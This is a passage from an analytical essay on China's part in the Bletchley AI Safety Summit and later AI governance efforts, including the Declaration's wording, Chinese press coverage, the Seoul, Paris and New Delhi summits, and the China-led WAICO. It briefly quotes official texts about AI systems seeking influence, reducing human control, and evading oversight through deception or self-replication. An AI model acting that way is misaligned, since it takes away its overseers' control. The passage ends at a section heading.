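*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's text of the agreement, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Union. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, none of them Chinese. The governments planned to build their own capacity to test frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They also planned to work with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", share results where they could do so securely, and eventually develop common standards. Like the Declaration, the agreement was a statement of plans and carried no penalties.

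Of the 28 countries at the summit, 18 were not on the list. They included China, India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and New Zealand, though three of the 18 belonged to the European Union. Absence alone therefore does not suggest that Britain distrusted a country. But China's absence left a larger gap in the plan than any other country's, because the agreement was about governments testing models developed by companies in their own countries. Few of the absent countries had companies anywhere near the frontier, while China had several, two of which were at the summit.

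Britain had a serious reason for leaving China out of the testing. Someone who tests whether a model can help to design a biological weapon or break into a network learns something about how to do it. Governments that regard China as a military rival would not want to share such results with it, and American companies would probably have been less willing to open their models to testers who might pass on what they found. Sunak thus accepted half of Truss's argument by inviting China only to the part of the summit that required little trust.

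China therefore endorsed the description of the danger but had no recognised part in the main plan for dealing with it. On Wednesday Wu had called for a system of testing, and on Thursday other governments announced one without China. The agreement gave Chinese critics who feared that the front-runners would write the rules better evidence than anything in the pause letter. The signatories did say that they would look to cooperate with more countries, and specifically mentioned developing ones. China says it is a developing country, but a Chinese official might reasonably have doubted that the signatories had it in mind.

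In the terms of securitization theory, Britain wanted China as an audience for the claim that frontier AI was dangerous, but not as a partner in the response. This makes China's behaviour at Bletchley harder to interpret. If Britain had invited China to join the testing scheme, China's answer would have been informative, because opening its models to foreign testers would have meant giving something up. As far as the public record shows, Britain did not invite it, so China's absence from the scheme is not evidence that it was insincere.

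British ministers did not always make clear that China was not part of the testing agreement. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement from Donelan's department on 9 November, listed the agreement first among the measures that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed, so a quick reader could have thought that China was included. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) more precisely attributes the agreement to "a number of countries" and companies with which they already had a "close partnership".

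China did have a place in the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio was to lead. Sunak said in his closing statement that every country had promised to nominate experts (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The Chair's Summary also lists Xi's initiative by name among the international efforts that participants had brought up, between a South Korean proposal and a declaration from Santiago. However, Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, titled its report on the summit *Invited to the sidelines* (2023).

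## What did China agree to when it signed the Bletchley Declaration?

China had no part in the testing agreement, so the Declaration is the best guide to what it accepted at Bletchley. The text published by the UK government carries no signatures and ends with a list of the "countries represented", though people usually say that China "signed" it. In its summary of the summit, the UK government wrote that the countries had "agreed to" the Declaration. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

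### The sentence about catastrophe

In the strongest sentence, the governments accepted that the capabilities of frontier models created "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation that AI might make worse. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the text.

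The governments also gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was, when it might happen or how many people it might kill. A government that thought the chance was one in a thousand could honestly agree to the sentence, and so could one that thought it was one in three.

An earlier draft of the declaration used stronger language. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted a version dated 16 October that had gone to the attendees. It already included the word "catastrophic", but it attributed the harm to the models' "most dangerous capabilities", which became "most significant capabilities" in the final text. The passage on control changed more. In the draft, AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". In the final text, risks may arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment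 with human intent", where alignment is the researchers' term for making an AI's goals match what people want. The draft described a machine that seeks power, as Bengio and Hinton had, while the final wording also covers one that merely misunderstands its instructions.

No public record shows who asked for the change. The case that it was China, an obvious candidate, is weak because Chinese officials had themselves been demanding that AI stay under human control. The European Commission is also a less likely candidate because, according to Milligan and Deutsch, it wanted a focus on advanced systems escaping control. More than two dozen other governments could have made the request, and Fortune (2023) mentioned a flurry of lobbying before the event. We know only that China accepted the final text, not what part it played in the drafting.

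### What the signatories promised

The governments agreed on a two-part agenda. They would identify the risks that worried them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them, and each would develop its own policies to keep people safe from those risks. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to keep talking, and wrote that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024".

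The declaration is not binding. It has no deadlines, budgets, inspectors or penalties, and it uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in total. Even on frontier risks, the signatories promise only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", so a government that did nothing could say it had not yet judged action appropriate. On domestic policy, China could claim that it had already started with its July rules for chatbots.

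The governments were a little firmer with companies. They said that those developing unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) overstates this as a call for developers to submit their frontier models for safety testing. The governments did not ask companies to submit anything, and only encouraged them to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

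*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the Declaration as a collection of platitudes that added nothing to the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted in 2021. But Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, called it an important step because it showed an international consensus that future frontier systems could do catastrophic harm if nobody made safety a priority. The Lowy commentary is right that the Declaration contains almost no obligations, but the Declaration's description of the danger is fairly strong, and that description is what matters in judging whether China accepted the warnings.

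### What Beijing could like and what was new

Much of the text would have pleased a Chinese negotiator. The governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the "development gap". They twice accepted that rules may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left China free to keep regulating chatbots in its own way. They favoured "pro-innovation" regulation and proposed to work through existing international bodies, so China did not have to accept a new regulator designed by its rivals.

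China did not get everything it wanted. In his speech at the summit, Wu Zhaohui defended open-source release and every country's equal right to develop AI, but neither is in the Declaration. The text also contains nothing about export controls, and it refers to human rights twice.

Other passages went further than Chinese officials had gone before. Zhang Jun had asked the Security Council in July for a stop button, but Chinese officials had mostly treated human control as a rule for people to follow. In the Declaration, China agreed that nobody fully understands what frontier models can do and that this makes the risks hard to predict, which is a reason the rule might be difficult to follow. It also agreed that catastrophic harm could be unintentional. Zhang had spoken of accidents too, but in connection with AI weapons, whereas the Declaration is about general-purpose models.

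The clause on developers also went further than the July rules, which exempted companies that trained a model without offering it to the public. The Declaration gives responsibility to whoever is "developing" frontier AI and treats safety as a concern throughout a system's life. By signing it, China accepted, on paper, that a laboratory can create a danger before it releases anything.

This probably demanded little of China in 2023. The governments defined frontier models as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) quotes a broker's figure of at least 130 large language models in China by then. But the country's best-known chatbot was still behind ChatGPT, so the duties fell mainly on American companies at first and would apply to Chinese ones only as they caught up.

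### How the wording changed on the way to Chinese readers

The warning about AI changed between the extinction statement and the Declaration, and again in Chinese accounts of the summit. The scientists and executives who signed the statement in May ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The governments at Bletchley left out extinction and the comparison, made a milder claim about catastrophe, and added the problem of control.

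The official Chinese account was milder still. Xinhua's report of 1 November on the delegation does not mention the Declaration or catastrophic harm. Its strongest statement is that the governance of AI has a bearing on "the fate of all of humanity", which could refer to great benefits as easily as to great dangers. The omission is some evidence that Beijing was hiding what it had agreed to, but not proof, since the report is about what the Chinese delegates said and is only one part of the official record.

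The newspapers were much less cautious. The Global Times reported in English on 2 November that China, the United States and others had signed a declaration that AI "poses catastrophic risk to humanity". This is stronger than the Declaration's own wording, which describes the harm only as potential and doesn't specify that it would fall on humanity as a whole. The article also puts "need for international action" in quotation marks, though the phrase is not in the Declaration, so the reporter probably worked from other news stories.

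A Chinese-language report by The Paper, a Shanghai news site, went further still. Huanqiu, the Chinese website of the Global Times, reposted it as *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"). The report said that 28 countries and the EU had agreed that AI posed a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity, and that the Declaration addressed fears that future models would threaten human survival. Citing American media, it added that the Declaration acknowledged a theoretical "extinction-level" threat, although the governments had acknowledged no such threat. It also said that Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had signed a warning about a threat to human survival.

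| Claim | Extinction statement | Declaration | Xinhua | Global Times | Huanqiu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| People could lose control of AI | No | Yes, mildly | No | No | Only in a quotation from Elon Musk |
| The risk ranks with pandemics and nuclear war | Yes | No | No | No | No |
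| Developing countries need more say in governing AI | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the last row shows, all three Chinese accounts added the Chinese delegation's demand that developing countries be better represented. In the Declaration, governments offered these countries help with AI. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar in Nanjing, told the Global Times that China could speak for the Global South and offer it an alternative to the Western approach. Another of the newspaper's experts complained that the like-minded countries were forming a "small circle" against China.

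The problem of control almost disappeared, which is odd because Wu had said in his speech that AI must remain under human control. But nobody seems to have kept the idea of catastrophe from Chinese readers, and the most alarming version was in Chinese. The reporters took much of their material from the Western press, so their articles show what editors were free to print but are weak evidence of what officials believed.

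### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The governments met three more times in the same series of summits, so we can compare China's choice at Bletchley with its later ones.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced two main texts. AI Seoul Summit (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union in one of them, the Seoul Declaration. These were the same governments that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. China was not among them, but it had not refused to join. According to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting on the second day. In the UK government's copy of the declaration, the leaders also promised to promote "democratic values", so they probably did not write it for China to sign.

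The ministers' text is the more useful test. China did not sign it, although Chinese officials had come to Seoul and joined that day's discussions on safety. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories, including the United States and Britain. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the list, and Ireland belongs to the European Union.

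The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was the most detailed text on severe risks that the summit series produced. The ministers recognised that a model might help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation". They planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without precautions, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. Two months earlier in Beijing, senior Chinese scientists had signed red lines against AI systems that deceive their makers or copy themselves. The Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement, although it covered the same dangers.

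None of the official accounts explains why China did not sign. Beijing may have objected to the thresholds, the promise to promote outside evaluations of frontier models, or the plan for AI safety institutes to share their methods, since China had no such institute then. It may also have resented its exclusion from the leaders' session the day before. The hosts may never have expected China to sign, though that is less likely here than with the testing agreement, because Chinese officials were at the meeting. At least one Chinese company did sign a separate set of safety commitments in Seoul.

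(China also declined to endorse a declaration on military AI in Seoul that September, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported, but that was a different series of summits.)

The positions were reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the statement and the United States and Britain did not (AI Action Summit, 2025). The statement is mostly about access to AI, jobs and the environment. It has one short paragraph on trust and safety and nothing on catastrophe. That paragraph commends the Seoul summit, whose ministerial statement China had not signed.

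Chinese state media now gave the signature prominence. Xinhua's report, which ran in China Daily as *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), mentions China's signing in its first sentence, unlike its report on the delegation at Bletchley. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) focused on the two countries that had refused. China also sent a more senior representative than it had to Bletchley, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. He offered to work with other countries to "safeguard security" and share the achievements of AI, according to RTHK (2025).

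China did not sign in Seoul, but a government that declines to sign is not necessarily denying the danger. Britain stayed out of the Paris statement partly because it found the text too weak on security. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a British spokesperson complained that the statement did not deal well enough with national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on inclusivity, the environment and multilateral institutions.

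All three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, according to the list in AI Impact Summit (2026). That list has 89 entries, while Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91. China endorsed the text even though few Chinese people seem to have attended the summit, which overlapped with Chinese New Year. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called their presence "almost nonexistent". The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Its section on security favours voluntary measures led by industry and contains nothing about frontier models or catastrophe.

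| Text | China | United States | Britain | Catastrophic or severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | One strong sentence, no specific measures |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Detailed, with plans for risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | No | No | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

China joined the Bletchley Declaration, so it did not avoid every text about catastrophe. It did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, which had a whole section on inclusivity, so attention to developing countries was not always enough to get its signature. It joined the United States in signing at Bletchley and New Delhi, so it was not simply doing the opposite of what the United States did.

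Across the four cases, China accepted the general texts and stayed out of the one that went into specifics, the Seoul statement. But a single absence is weak evidence that specificity was the reason, since the Seoul statement differed from the others in several ways. The hosts of the later summits also stopped writing about catastrophe, so China had no further chance in this series to accept or refuse a text about it.

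### How much a signature proves

Signing an unenforceable text is weak evidence that a government believes it, because a government that does not believe it has little reason to refuse. Signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 brought China a place at the summit and some goodwill, and required almost nothing of it.

China's signature is weak evidence that Beijing believes in the danger, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose an observer is 50 per cent confident that Beijing believes in it. If a convinced government would sign 95 per cent of the time and an unconvinced one 80 per cent, the signature should raise that confidence to only about 54 per cent. If an unconvinced government would sign only half the time, the signature should raise it to about 66 per cent. China's absence from the Seoul statement shows that it does not sign every such document. That is a reason to give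 its signature at Bletchley slightly more weight.

The signature shows at least that Chinese officials did not find a sentence about catastrophic harm too foolish, or too useful to the Americans, to accept. After that, China could hardly dismiss the whole idea as a Western invention without contradicting itself. We cannot tell from the signature how likely the leaders thought a catastrophe was, what they would have given up to prevent one, or whether Xi Jinping shared whatever view the science ministry held.

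The same caution applies to the other signatories. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, attended the summit and said that week that threats already doing harm also needed action, and that they felt existential to many people. Huanqiu told its Chinese readers that she seemed more worried about these present threats than about the distant dangers that concerned Sunak. Yet the American and British governments agreed to the same sentence in the declaration.

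Signing the declaration may also have had effects regardless of what the government believed at the time. Singer and colleagues think the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China. Chinese scientists seeking money or attention for the problem could now cite a text their government had accepted.

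## Were the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley process rival bids for leadership?

Britain set the agenda at Bletchley, chose the guests and decided which meetings China could join. Two weeks before the summit, Xi Jinping had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China had drafted alone. If Xi meant the Initiative to compete with Bletchley, China may have signed the Declaration mainly to keep watch on a rival process. But he may simply have wanted China to work on the same problem in two places, as governments often do.

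### What Xi proposed

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The Belt and Road is China's programme of financing and building roads, ports and power stations abroad, mostly in developing countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson grouped the Initiative with three of Xi's earlier programmes, on global development, security and civilization (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

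Five days later Ambassador Zhang Jun sent the text to the UN Secretary-General. The UN circulated it to the General Assembly on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN to circulate it under five agenda items. One concerned the treaty that bans biological weapons, although the Initiative does not mention such weapons.

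The Global AI Governance Initiative fills about two pages and has no deadlines, budget or place to sign. In it, China asked developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", but did not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a system that failed them. The opening paragraph states that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity", but the text does not mention extinction or catastrophe.

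China was more specific about access to the technology. It said all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI. It also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which Chatham House read as a reference to American policy. It supported discussions at the UN about "an international institution to govern AI".

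Under the Initiative's sovereignty clause, anyone supplying AI to another country should strictly obey that country's laws, and nobody should use AI to interfere in its "social systems and social order". If other countries accepted this clause, an American company offering a chatbot in China would have to apply China's rules on political content, and a Chinese company in Europe would have to follow European law.

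On the day of the launch, the foreign ministry listed what it considered the Initiative's core components, including testing by risk level, opposition to exclusive groups, the UN institution and help for developing countries. The list did not include the sentence about human control, though the ministry did want AI to be "controllable". Global Times' launch-day report, *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), also omitted the sentence, while quoting several other clauses at length. Sheehan later treated that sentence as the leadership's endorsement of a central idea in AI safety. The officials and editors who first presented the Initiative to foreigners seem to have thought other parts mattered more.

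### The two programmes side by side

| | Global AI Governance Initiative | Bletchley process |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | China | Britain, then a different host for each summit |
| Who takes part | Every country in principle, but nobody signs | Invited governments, with AI companies and researchers |
| Which risks come first | Foreign interference, and misuse by terrorists and criminals | Catastrophic harm from frontier models, at least in 2023 |
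| Access to technology | Equal rights, open-source release, no barriers in the supply chain | Help for developing countries, nothing on export controls |
| Where authority should sit | With sovereign states, and perhaps a new institution discussed at the UN | With national governments, helped by existing bodies and a research network |

Most governments could have accepted both texts without contradicting themselves. Both place a duty on developers, demand testing, promise help to poorer countries, and leave governments free to regulate in their own way. The United States was the important exception, because endorsing the Initiative would have meant condemning its own export controls. Signing the Bletchley Declaration required no change to its chip policy.

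Britain's testing agreement is a less clear case. Testing models for dangerous abilities does not in itself obstruct other countries' AI, but Chinese critics feared that whoever set the tests could use them to do so.

Although the texts are similar, the two governments could have wanted the same policy and still competed to lead it. In June 2023, Sunak said he wanted to make Britain both the "intellectual home" and the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, International Business Times reported. China's state press was just as open about competing. The *Global Times* contrasted the Initiative with an American "blockade" and complained that Western countries were writing rules to protect their own interests. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert who later mocked the idea of a slowdown, told the newspaper that countries lagging in AI should help set the rules "instead of being spectators".

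His remark was aimed at countries that Britain had largely left out. Twenty-eight countries attended the Bletchley summit, and most of the governments at the Belt and Road Forum were not among them. The countries Ma had in mind had few laboratories near the frontier of AI and no say over the ones that existed. The Bletchley declaration concerned models they could neither build nor inspect, so it offered them less than a promise of training, open-source software and a part in making the rules.

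China did not treat the Initiative and the Bletchley process as alternatives. Wu Zhaohui went to Bletchley two weeks after the Initiative's launch and repeated its themes. Sending him would have made little sense if Beijing had wanted the summit to fail, since Sunak needed China there to call the event global.

### When each event was planned

Suspicion about the Initiative is based largely on its timing, which made it look like a response to the new American chip rules and an attempt to upstage Bletchley.

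The Initiative was almost certainly finished before the new chip rules came out, so the rules can't explain its text. The Department of Commerce released them in Washington on 17 October, when it was already evening in Beijing. Xi spoke the next morning, and the foreign ministry posted its summary of the Initiative before two that afternoon. Chinese officials could hardly have drafted a document in Xi's name and cleared it through several ministries in one night. They also didn't need the new rules to feel aggrieved, since the original controls were a year old and Zhang Jun had already complained about American obstruction in July. Newspapers used the new rules as an angle in covering the Initiative.

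The forum's date is weak evidence of a plan to upstage Britain. In November 2022, Xi had raised the idea of holding the forum, and 2023 was the tenth anniversary of the Belt and Road. Sunak announced his summit in June 2023 and fixed its dates in August. China was therefore planning a forum for that year before Sunak announced his summit, although Beijing may have chosen the exact days later.

Xi's officials could still have decided to put AI into his speech with Bletchley in mind, at any time that summer. Besides drawing attention away from the summit, they had a diplomatic reason to do so, since a government about to negotiate over someone else's text often wants its own position on record first. A draft of the Declaration dated 16 October had already gone to the countries attending. No public document shows which motive counted for more. Rivalry with Britain is possible, but the dates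 alone support it no better than ordinary diplomatic preparation.

### From a speech to an organisation

China's later use of the Initiative is better evidence of its ambitions. China first took it to the UN General Assembly, where the rivalry was mild. The Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, adopted in March, on safe and trustworthy AI. It had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), and China was one of them. China led the second, adopted on 1 July, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. It had more than 140 co-sponsors and American support.

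China's total was higher, but co-sponsoring a resolution commits a government to nothing, and many countries backed both. The difference in subject is more revealing, because China had chosen the part of its Initiative that hardly any government would oppose and did not ask the Assembly to condemn export controls.

On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China wanted to create a world AI cooperation organisation, as reported in China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. According to the translated text in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Most of the plan's thirteen points are about the opportunities, including computing infrastructure, data, industry and open-source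 development. The tenth point, on safety, calls for risk assessment, tiered management and a system of testing, much as in 2023.

Xi promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that autumn at the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. The United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi gave the keynote speech the next day. China had sent a vice-minister to Bletchley, but it involved its president, premier and foreign minister in launching WAICO.

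Eight more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed at the end of July, as recorded in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 members, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

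SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists the first 37 members. It counts sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had also been at Bletchley. No G7 member joined. India, the largest developing country other than China, also stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

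### What WAICO offers its members

The Chinese government has promised benefits and hardly any obligations. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) ("The World AI Cooperation Organization will focus on three areas of work") lists the organization's tasks as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that have AI resources with those that need them, and supporting the UN. Membership will not affect a country's dealings with non-members or unnecessarily constrain its AI development. Xi also pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

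The promise about constraints probably helped WAICO recruit members, but it also makes governments unlikely to agree there on limits to the most powerful systems. The founding agreement includes safety among its aims, and a member could argue that a limit on dangerous models is a necessary constraint. But none of the three tasks resembles the system for testing AI by level of risk that Wu had called for at Bletchley.

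WAICO also differs from the institution China had in mind in 2023. The Initiative supported discussions "within the United Nations framework", whereas WAICO is an independent organisation based in Shanghai. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, described it as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. Guterres viewed it more favourably, calling it a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But he was a guest at the ceremony and wanted every country to have a voice, so his praise is only modest evidence that WAICO and the UN will work well together.

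WAICO was still not a working organisation by late 2026. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* ("Foreign Ministry: more countries are welcome to join the World AI Cooperation Organization") (2026), so no signatory had ratified for almost four months after the ceremony. The Next Web had reported in the summer that WAICO had set up its secretariat, but Guo still spoke of preparations and of getting the organisation running. He also put the number of founding members at 38, the same as in August, so recruitment seems to have slowed.

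Outside observers disagree about how much this matters. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see the wider diplomatic campaign as a danger to the American position. Two of the experts interviewed for *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, were more restrained. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thinks China is building parallel institutions that will make its state-centred approach seem normal, but he considers its leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. Veronika Blablová, a CEIAS researcher, doubts that WAICO's main purpose is to write rules. It seems to her mostly a way to group together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

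Blablová has the better evidence so far. The training places and cooperation centres that Xi announced are the kind of thing China already offers its partners, whereas WAICO has issued no standards. She also suggests that Beijing could benefit without any standards, by gaining a permanent group of countries likely to support its positions at the UN. Caster worries about what may happen once WAICO starts training officials, which nobody can test yet.

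### What became of the Bletchley programme

Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes by the end of the Bletchley summit. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 institutes or equivalent offices from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not a member.

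Then the word "safety" began to disappear from the names of these bodies. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network dropped the word in December and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. Chinese uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", so the British change is almost invisible in translation.

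The testing continued. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most advanced models. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency are in charge of the scheme. American officials are doing some of what the governments at Bletchley had planned, but they treat it as a matter of national security and talk much less about a common international standard.

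The summits moved further away from safety, as their titles suggest. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* welcomed the New Delhi summit as a decisive turn away from theoretical hazards, but Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* compares such summits to trade shows.

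China did not cause this change. Britain renamed its own institute, the Trump administration wanted faster adoption of AI, and France and India had industries to promote. But the result suited Beijing, because by 2026 the declarations from the summits Britain had started were much closer to the Initiative's themes than to the warnings of 2023.

The scientific side of Bletchley, Bengio's report on AI risk, lasted better and has partly merged with what China asked for. In August 2025 the General Assembly established its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all 193 member states. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two reports were helping different forums converge on the same list of risks. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can govern anything, so they fall short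 of the institution mentioned in the Initiative. But they have brought the scientist most associated with the Western warnings into the UN, where China wanted the discussion held.

### Which bid gained followers

The summits have attracted more signatories than WAICO has members. The Bletchley process began with 28 countries and the European Union, and more than 90 countries signed in New Delhi, according to the Global Network Initiative. WAICO had 38 members at last count. But the New Delhi signatories were not endorsing Bletchley's central claim about catastrophe, which had not appeared in the summits' declarations since Seoul.

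WAICO did better as a standing organisation. It attracted nearly four times as many governments as the institutes' network, which had ten members in 2024, though the network's members were selected for technical ability and WAICO's did not need any. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (闫, 2026), a commentary published on a state website in July 2026, overstates the case by treating the founding as proof of China's appeal. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference in Shanghai, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but most of the countries left without signing.

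SESEC also repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have almost half the world's land and population. The population figure looks high, and China accounts for more than a third of those people. The 28 countries at Bletchley have considerably more people, because they included both China and India.

China's priorities gained more support than its organisation did. Before the first UN dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This is the best available evidence of what states want from AI governance, and the governments' ranking is closer to the Initiative's priorities than to the Bletchley Declaration's. It does not show that the governments were following Beijing, since many of them wanted technology and training long before Xi offered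 any. They also face a real shortage. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

Neither programme has the members it would need to control frontier AI, because neither has included both the United States and China. The United States was in the institutes' network, and China is in WAICO. A country without frontier laboratories can do little about the danger the scientists described in 2023, however many organisations it joins.

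By 2026 Britain was no longer China's main competitor. The United States had founded Pax Silica, a group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, with Britain among the seven original members. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, and 35 countries, including the United States, had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity. The Next Web reports that the State Department drafted a letter warning signatories of that statement against "duplicative initiatives" and arguing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft named neither China nor WAICO, and officials had not sent it when the article appeared.

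Some governments have joined both Western-led and Chinese-led initiatives. Kenya attended the Bletchley summit, joined the international network of AI safety institutes, and then became a founding member of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Kazakhstan joined the US-led Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and its president travelled to Shanghai to praise China's leadership.

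## Was China's acceptance sincere, tactical or a bid for standing?

Observers explain China's acceptance of the Bletchley Declaration in three ways. If it was sincere, Chinese leaders signed partly because they thought frontier AI might cause a catastrophe. If it was tactical, they would have signed whatever they thought of the danger, because signing was useful and had few drawbacks. If it was a bid for standing, they wanted China to be recognized as one of the few powers that write the rules. Kazakhstan's membership of both an American and a Chinese group shows that a government can join something without sharing all its founders' purposes, and China may have done the same at Bletchley.

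The tactical and standing explanations are easy to mix up because in both, China wants to take part in international talks on AI. If its motive was tactical, it wanted to block rules it disliked, whereas if it was seeking standing, it would have wanted to be included even in talks that decided nothing.

Observers had a similar argument over China's motives when it signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (The Japan Times, 1999) reports that some commentators thought China had given in to international pressure, while others thought it was worried about losing Japanese aid. The article itself assumes that China expected a technical breakthrough that would make tests unnecessary. None of these explanations requires Chinese leaders to have changed their minds about nuclear weapons.

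### Advisers who were worried

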